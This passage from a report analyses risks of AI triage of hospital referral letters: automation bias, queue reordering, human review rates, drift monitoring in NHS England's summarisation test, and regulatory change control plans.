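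Time pressure made the experts in that experiment commit larger errors when they gave way, but it did not make them give way more often. Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A successful pilot could build similar trust before the system makes its first serious mistake.

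### Changing the order of the queue

Even if clinicians read every letter and reject every wrong suggestion, the system can still do harm by changing the order in which they read them. Suppose 100 letters are waiting, 10 of them urgent, and staff read 20 a day. If staff read them in random order, a letter waits 2.5 days on average. Now suppose the system flags 15 letters, nine of them urgent, and staff read the flagged letters first.

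| Letters | Place in the queue | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Any letter, without the system** | 1 to 100 | 2.5 days |
| **Flagged** | 1 to 15 | 0.4 days |
| **Not flagged, including one urgent letter** | 16 to 100 | 2.9 days |

The average wait for the ten urgent letters falls from 2.5 days to about 0.65, but the missed letter waits longer because, on average, seven or eight flagged letters have moved ahead of it.

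The example so far assumes no new letters arrive. In a real clinic, each newly flagged letter also goes ahead of the missed one. If new flagged letters take up a share *f* of each day's reading, the missed letter's average wait becomes 2.9 / (1 − *f*) days.

| New flagged letters a day | Readings left for other letters | Average wait for the missed letter |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 2.9 days |
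| **3** | 17 | 3.4 days |
| **6** | 14 | 4.1 days |
| **10** | 10 | 5.8 days |
| **20** | 0 | Nobody ever reads it |

Without the system, new letters would join the back of the queue and the average wait would stay at 2.5 days. Over-triage therefore directly harms a patient whose urgent letter the system missed, because each false alarm takes up reviewing time that could have gone to that letter.

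*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical model of software that prioritises scans. In the model, developed by FDA researchers, flagged scans go first and interrupt the reading of unflagged ones. In one example, a single radiologist needs 10 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time, and the software flags 95% of diseased patients and 11% of the others. Diseased patients then wait about 36 minutes less on average, according to the paper's summary chart, which agrees with its formulas. The text puts the saving at about an hour, which can't be right because the average wait without the software is only 40 minutes.

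By the same formulas, a flagged scan waits about 2 minutes and an unflagged one about 49. The one diseased patient in 20 whom the software misses therefore waits 9 minutes longer than before, which the average does not show. If the radiologist were busy 95% of the time, the added wait would be about 45 minutes. Prioritising saves the most time in busy departments, which is also where it delays missed patients the most.

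Results from an American hospital fit the model reasonably well. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared reporting times before and after the hospital introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. For patients with clots, the average time to a first report fell by 22 minutes in working hours, from 69 to 47. Outside working hours, when scans arrived less often, it fell by about 3 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The model had predicted reductions of 30 and 2 minutes.

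Software can also delay urgent patients whose disease it doesn't look for. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to several diseases and found that such delays could be substantial. For example, a bowel clinic's system might be good at spotting suspected cancer but poor at recognising severe inflammatory bowel disease. Patients with severe inflammatory bowel disease would then wait behind everyone flagged for suspected cancer, including the false alarms. The simulation software, which estimates both time saved and delays, is in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. A hospital could adapt the approach to letters by entering its own letter volumes, reading times and error rates.

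### Whether to count review as a risk control

Risk-management standards accept human review as a protective measure, though they prefer a safer design. There is good evidence that review removes errors. A review of research on voice technology, *For the record*, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six doctors removed the mistake, but the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in.

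Doctors may also copy from AI less in practice than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients, in which doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that were almost indistinguishable from other doctors' notes. The researchers take this as strong evidence against direct copying, but the comparison does not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed.

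This evidence is weaker for triage than it looks. A doctor checking a consultation note can remember the patient, but a triage nurse usually has only the letter. The errors that matter most in triage are often omissions, which *For the record* describes as particularly difficult to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The nurse may also make the same mistake as the model, for example if the words "routine appointment" in the first line mislead both.

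Human review also tends to get worse as the system gets better. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when AI rarely makes errors. In an invented example, a system puts 20% of urgent letters in too low a category and staff catch 60% of those errors, which leaves 8% of urgent letters in the wrong queue. A new version halves the error rate to 10%, but staff relax and catch only 10% of the errors, which leaves 9% in the wrong queue. A hospital therefore can't measure the software and the staff separately, then assume that both results will still hold after an upgrade.

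*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians who use AI to draft documents, and they reported verifying 70% of the output on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, while those who had already encountered errors checked more. Some may have sensibly focused on the riskiest passages, but the survey could not distinguish this from complacency. Official guidance on AI scribes nevertheless treats checking by clinicians as the central safeguard. *Regulating the drafting fiction* finds that the guidance documents differ on what checking should detect, and argues that automation bias makes it an unstable safeguard.

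A safety case should count human review as a safeguard, but it should assume that reviewers catch only the share of the model's errors that the hospital has measured with its own staff and review screen. It should assume that review catches no errors in letters that nobody opens.

The hospital can measure the catch rate with the planted errors suggested earlier. If staff correct 45 of 60, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 84%. The safety case should use the lower end. When staff miss a planted error, the hospital has to reverse it before it affects an appointment. It should also keep planted errors rare, since a nurse who sees one in every ten letters will probably check more carefully than usual.

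### Making review stronger

The surest way to avoid automation bias is to hide the system's category until the clinician has read the letter and recorded their own. If the clinician and the system each miss 20% of urgent letters and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If the system also misses half of the letters that the clinician misses, both will miss 10%. This design saves no reading time, so its benefit has to come from fewer errors.

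Recording a judgement first is not enough, because the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study did that and still gave up 17 correct answers. The software should keep the more urgent of the two categories until a second clinician has read the letter. This will increase over-triage, but it prevents a persuasive wrong answer from moving a patient down the queue. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians' diagnoses improved whether AI gave the first opinion or the second. The order may matter little on average, but that doesn't show what happens when the AI is wrong.

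A random audit of letters marked routine is essential when clinicians read only the letters marked urgent, because nothing else in that arrangement measures under-triage. In the earlier example, the routine pile contained 925 letters, of which ten were urgent. A clinician who re-reads 50 of them a month has a 43% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Over six months, the audit would probably find about three of the 60 missed patients, so it can show that the system has a problem but protects very few of the people affected.

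The hospital can also select letters that the system is more likely to have misclassified, such as those where the GP asked for a faster appointment than the system proposed. That would find more missed patients for the same effort, but only the random sample can estimate the total number missed. The auditor should receive routine and urgent letters mixed together, without the system's categories, or automation bias will affect the audit too.

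A maximum wait before a clinician reads any letter protects every missed patient, though more slowly. Clinicians who would have read only the letters flagged as urgent eventually read them all, and the limit also reduces the harm from reordering the queue. The hospital needs enough staff to meet the limit. In the queue example with six new flagged letters a day, the last of the original 100 letters waits about seven days. To read all of them within five days, staff would have to read 26 letters a day instead of 20. If the hospital can't provide enough staff for that, it needs a rule that moves the oldest letters ahead of newly flagged ones.

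Showing the source text beside the category lets a reviewer check a quotation quickly, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the dermatology study, when the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. *AI Consilium* describes similar evidence from an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

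For the invented letter, a screen that shows "routine" beside the quotation "Probably irritable bowel" would be accurate but dangerous, because the quotation supports the category and gives the nurse little reason to look further. A safer screen would show the whole letter, with the same fields at the top for every patient, whatever category the system chose. For a bowel referral, the first field would be the compulsory stool test field described earlier.

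## Changes and monitoring after approval

A hospital approves one version of a triage system, using evidence from letters from a particular period. The seventh premise of the safety case is that the other six remain true when the software, the letters or the rules change. The hospital will hear about some of these changes in advance, but others could go unnoticed for months.

| What changes | Example | Would the hospital notice? |
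|---|---|---|
| **The supplier's model** | The model company retires a version, so the supplier switches to a newer one | Only if the contract requires notice or the software records the exact version |
| **The prompt** | The supplier adds a sentence about anaemia | Yes, if hospital staff make the edit; otherwise perhaps not |
| **Letter templates** | GP software moves test results to a second page | Probably not, until somebody sees that results are missing |
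| **Referral rules** | NICE lowers the stool test threshold | Clinicians would, but they may not think of the prompt |
| **Patients** | A publicity campaign brings in many people with mild symptoms | Slowly, from referral numbers |

New templates, rules and patients can all make the system less accurate even if nobody edits the software. Engineers call this drift. (TORTUS used the word differently, for notes that went beyond its product's purpose.) Suppose NICE lowered the threshold from 10 to 7 but the prompt still used 10. The system would treat a result of 8 as it did before, so a monitor that looked for unusual outputs would miss the error.

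### NHS England's Safe Summarisation test

NHS England has tested whether monitoring can detect changes in Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising the notes from a patient's hospital stay. The MHRA published the results in a case study report in July 2026. All the notes were synthetic and the tool does not judge urgency, so the test can inform monitoring methods but provides no error rates for referral letters.

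The tool first uses a language model to copy quotations for each section of the summary, and ordinary software checks them against the notes. The model then writes the summary from those quotations in further calls. A separate call lists points for the clinician to check, and the clinician accepts, edits or rewrites each section.

If the first stage leaves out a fact, the second stage has no quotation to recover it from. Asgari and colleagues found that GPT-4 made more major errors when it wrote notes from an extracted list, so a supplier that copies this design should compare it with a simpler design.

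Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, scored the summaries for groundedness (the share of sentences that the notes support), completeness (the share of required points that the summary covers), conciseness, readability and toxicity.

#### A new model and new prompts

In the first scenario, the team replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7, which wrote the summaries, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran the new model on two weeks of notes. Completeness and conciseness improved, but readability fell. The newer model fitted more information into each summary, and the judge described some instructions as "precise but packed together". The team had compared the models on paper beforehand, on factors such as their training and how they handle long text, and had not expected readability to fall.

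The team had also decided in advance that no score should get significantly worse. The swap failed that test, although the MHRA case study presents the fall in readability as a signal for people to interpret. The team has a reasonable excuse, because the judge scored readability for a non-clinical reader and many of the tool's users are clinicians. But a test gives little protection if the team can reinterpret it after seeing the result.

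In the second scenario, the team added a few sentences to the start of the prompt. Telling the model that it was a senior consultant raised completeness, and telling it that it was an administrative assistant with no medical training raised readability. Because even these short additions had measurable effects, a supplier should test a prompt edit as it would a new model. NHS England also recommends changing only one type of instruction at a time, so that developers can tell what caused a difference.

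#### Five hundred runs of the same notes

The team put the same notes through the summariser and the judge 500 times to see how much the scores varied by chance. Groundedness stayed at 1.0 and toxicity at 0. Readability and conciseness were usually high but occasionally low, and completeness varied widely.

Completeness is the measure closest to a count of omissions, and it improved with both the new model and the consultant prompt. But NHS England concluded that its way of measuring completeness was probably inadequate, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. The perfect groundedness score is also hard to interpret. The safeguards may have worked, as the team believes, or the judge may have been too lenient.

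Nobody had calibrated the judge against clinicians' scores for this tool. The judge was also the model that wrote the original summaries, so it could have missed its own kinds of mistake. The team didn't test for bias or weight errors by severity, so a missing allergy could count the same as a missing travel history.

The team also developed a second method, which looks more useful for letters. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer, such as whether the patient has any allergies. A model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scores how similar the answers are. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the score is zero. A hospital could likewise ask "What was the stool test result?" to check whether the summary still includes the decisive fact after an update.

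#### The disease that the monitoring missed

For the third scenario, the team inserted an invented disease, called X, halfway through four weeks of notes. The change was not detectable from the scores. NHS England suggests two reasons. The summarising model could infer roughly what disease X was from the surrounding text, so its summaries may have been good. The judge also had no information about disease X, so it may have missed errors. Only the first explanation is reassuring, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

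The team then removed the symptoms and other context, leaving only direct mentions of disease X. This time completeness fell, but it returned to its earlier level after the team gave the model background information. NHS England acknowledges that this was artificial drift, because the later notes contained less information.

Triage could make such a problem even harder to notice. A model might accurately summarise a letter about a new disease but have no basis for judging how urgent the disease is. NHS England thinks that monitoring the input and collecting quick feedback from users would work better than automated scores. For letters, ordinary software could measure the share of bowel referrals that arrive each week without a stool test result. A jump from 10% to 25% would suggest a new template or a scanning fault, whatever categories the model assigned.

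The case study describes its framework as "plausible and internally consistent, rather than proven in live conditions". No clinicians used it under time pressure, and the team did not test it across several hospitals.

### Edit depth as a sign of reliance

NHS England ran out of time to test whether monitoring could detect clinicians relying too much on the tool. A related project recorded edit depth, the number of changes a clinician makes to a summary before accepting it. In one case, edit depth showed that users had responded badly to a change in the model.

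A fall in edit depth is harder to interpret, because clinicians may be checking less or the summaries may have improved. The same is true for letters if the share of proposed categories that staff change falls, say from 8% to 3% after an update. Planted errors would help to show which explanation is right. If staff still catch 75% of them, the system has probably improved, but if they now catch 40%, the hospital has lost part of its safeguard.

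MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) suggests tracking review time as well as edit depth, because human oversight can weaken over a product's life.

### Why the miss rate is hard to monitor

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 letters a month, of which 50 are urgent, and clinicians read only the letters the system marks as urgent. An update then doubles the number of urgent letters the system misses.

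| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent letters missed** | 5 | 10 |
| **Urgent letters found** | 45 | 40 |
| **False alarms** | 35 | 35 |
| **Letters marked urgent** | 80 | 75 |

The hospital's records contain every row except the first. The number of false alarms is unchanged, and the fall in urgent letters found, from 45 to 40, is well within normal monthly variation. The dashboard therefore would not show that the miss rate has risen from 10% to 20%.

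A random audit of routine letters can detect the doubling of the miss rate, but slowly. Even if the hospital knew the old rate exactly, it would have to re-read about 1,700 routine letters for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 100 letters a month, that takes 17 months. Later cancer diagnoses would also reveal some missed patients, but only after the delay that triage is meant to prevent.

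Eye2Gene, software that predicts which gene is causing an inherited eye disease, has a similar problem. Its developers explain in the MHRA case studies that genetic tests are inconclusive in over 40% of cases. For those patients, nobody can confirm whether the software was right, so monitoring can't reliably trigger an update. A hospital using a model on referral letters is better off, because staff can read the letters to check the model's judgements.

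Running a fixed set of test letters through the old and new versions of the model is much faster than an audit. If the old version misses 30 of 300 urgent letters and the new one misses 60, the hospital finds out before release. But a fixed set can't reveal a new letter template or a change in patients, so the hospital needs the audit too.

### Predetermined change control plans

*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), divides a change control plan, which sets out permitted changes and how they will be tested, into three parts. The first describes each change and the reason for it. The second gives the tests, the pass marks and how the manufacturer will release the change and tell users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

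Every change must stay within the product's original intended purpose, and a change that fails its test must not go ahead. Changes to the plan itself will usually need new approval. The plan should also specify whether each change will reach every customer or only one site. This matters for letters because a prompt adjusted to one hospital's templates may perform worse at another.

#### Great Britain

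Under the current rules, a manufacturer must decide whether a change to a certified device is significant enough to need notification or reassessment. The MHRA says that the guidance is fragmented and dated, and that the approved bodies that certify devices are still working out how to apply it to AI.

The draft 2026 Regulations would give change control plans a legal role. Latham & Watkins explain that once an approved body had approved the plan, the manufacturer could make the listed changes to its software without full re-certification. None of the draft is in force yet, and Hill (2026) warned in *MHRA Publishes Draft Statutory Instrument for Future Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* that consultation responses could delay these provisions. The government also wants powers for a future device licensing regime, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled*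 (2026), so the route could change again.

The provisions would apply only to products that an approved body oversees, which excludes class I products. Safe Summarisation would therefore not qualify, because NHS England intends to self-certify it as class I. Nor would a letter system that its supplier had self-certified as class I. The supplier could still write a plan, but no approved body would have to read it, so the hospital would need to make the plan part of the contract.

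#### The United States and the European Union

American law has allowed these plans since December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices two years later. If the agency authorises a plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission. This applies only to versions of a letter system that count as devices in the United States.

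NHS England and the other participants in the MHRA project found that EU device law gives less specific direction. Manufacturers generally need their notified body's approval for substantial changes. Under the AI Act, a change that the manufacturer planned in the first conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. But the duties under device law still apply to such a change, and the Act's high-risk rules for devices are not due to apply until August 2028.

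Because Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices, a hospital in Leeds could buy a letter system whose manufacturer submits updates to a notified body in Germany. The government plans to make this acceptance permanent but still needs legislation to do so, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026).

### How small changes add up

If a plan lets each new version miss one more urgent letter per hundred than the version before, a system that began by missing 5 in 100 could be missing 15 after ten updates, even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the one the hospital originally approved would prevent this.

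Small changes to the screen can also add up. A supplier might first add a summary above each letter, then a button that sorts letters by urgency, then a default view that hides the routine ones. Each is a modest improvement that doesn't change the model. But the system began by suggesting categories to a clinician who read every letter, and after all three changes nobody reads the letters it classes as routine.

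In an MHRA workshop on a weight-loss product, participants saw a combination of individually low-risk features as a medical device. The MHRA concludes that the type of technical change does not determine how significant the change is. Replacing a model could matter less than removing the click a nurse uses to confirm an urgency category.

A fixed test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a supplier keeps adjusting the prompt until it passes, the prompt may come to suit those particular letters. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

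### An example plan for the letter system

This invented plan is for a system that suggests categories for typed adult bowel referrals, with a clinician reading every letter.

| | Permitted under the plan | Needs new approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | A newer version from the same company | A model from another company |
| **Prompt** | Abbreviations, clearer wording, an updated NICE threshold | A new policy on which patients can wait |
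| **Letters** | New templates for typed bowel referrals | Faxes, children or other clinics |
| **Human review** | More reading by clinicians | Less reading by clinicians |

The hospital tests every new version on the same 1,000 past letters categorised by a panel, 300 of them urgent. It also uses a fixed set of 100 pairs of letters, where the two letters in each pair differ by one negation or hedge. It runs each letter three times and counts an urgent letter as missed if any run misses it. The supplier receives the scores but not the letters, and gets two attempts at the test for each change.

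| Part of the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| **300 urgent letters** | No more than 8 missed |
| **Letters with a stool test result of 10 or more** | None marked routine |
| **700 other letters** | No more than 70 marked urgent |
| **30 negation pairs that should change the category** | At least 29 correct |
| **30 hedge pairs that should change the category** | At least 27 correct |
| **40 pairs that should not change it** | At least 38 correct |

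If a model misses 8 of 300 urgent letters, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate on letters like these is below 5%. A clinician also reads every urgent letter that the originally approved version got right and the new version missed, because eight new misses involving the same disease would be a warning even if the total number of misses was low enough to pass.

The new version then runs silently for four weeks, processing live letters alongside the old one without showing its output to triage staff. A clinician reads each letter on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 3% of 1,000 letters, the clinician reads only 30. This method can't find urgent letters that both versions miss.

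The supplier keeps the previous version ready and shows, before releasing a new one, that it can roll back within an hour. After a rollback, clinicians re-read every letter that the faulty version marked as routine. If the model company has already retired the old model, the hospital has to return to manual triage, so it needs enough trained staff to do that at short notice.

*Triggers for stopping.* The hospital suspends the system if any of these happens:

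- a letter fails to reach a queue and nobody can explain why within one working day;
- a letter with a stool test result of 10 or more enters the routine queue before a clinician has read it;
- the share of letters without a stool test result doubles within a week;
- staff catch fewer than 60% of planted errors over three months;
- a month's audit of 100 letters marked routine finds three or more urgent ones;
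- the model's version changes without notice.

If a fault is in one hospital's templates, it may be enough to stop the system there, but if the fault is in the model, the system should be stopped everywhere. The audit trigger is weak by itself, because in the clinic described earlier it would go off in only about half of the months even if the system missed half of all urgent letters.

*Fresh validation.* After five permitted changes or one year, whichever comes first, the hospital repeats the full test on new letters. It then replaces part of the fixed set with these letters so that the set reflects current templates and patients.

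### Surveillance and incident reports

Manufacturers have legal duties after they sell a device. British rules on post-market surveillance (monitoring a product in use) changed in June 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, 2026). The MHRA says the new rules put more emphasis on continuous monitoring and evidence from real use. They also cover class I devices, but TORTUS points out in its MHRA case study that no approved body oversees how class I manufacturers carry out surveillance.

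Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Harm can be indirect, so a late cancer diagnosis may qualify if the software contributed to the delay.

Hospital staff can report device problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and should also tell the supplier, because its other customers may have the same fault. If an incident causes moderate or severe harm, the hospital has a legal duty to tell the patient. The manufacturer's reporting duties would probably not apply to the copying version, but England's clinical safety standards still call for the supplier and the hospital to manage safety incidents.

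These duties work best for faults that people notice. The MHRA observes that the surveillance rules are based on the assumption that changes in performance are discrete and detectable, while an AI system's performance may change gradually. If the system marked the invented letter as routine and the man in it turned out to have cancer eight months later, his doctors might blame the waiting list and never check the category the system gave his letter.

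The hospital can trace a cancer diagnosis back to the system's original output if it stores each letter with that output, the software version and the reviewer's name. Whenever a patient on the routine list is diagnosed with cancer, somebody should retrieve the stored record and run the letter through the current version. If the current version also classifies the letter as routine, other patients may be waiting because of the same fault.
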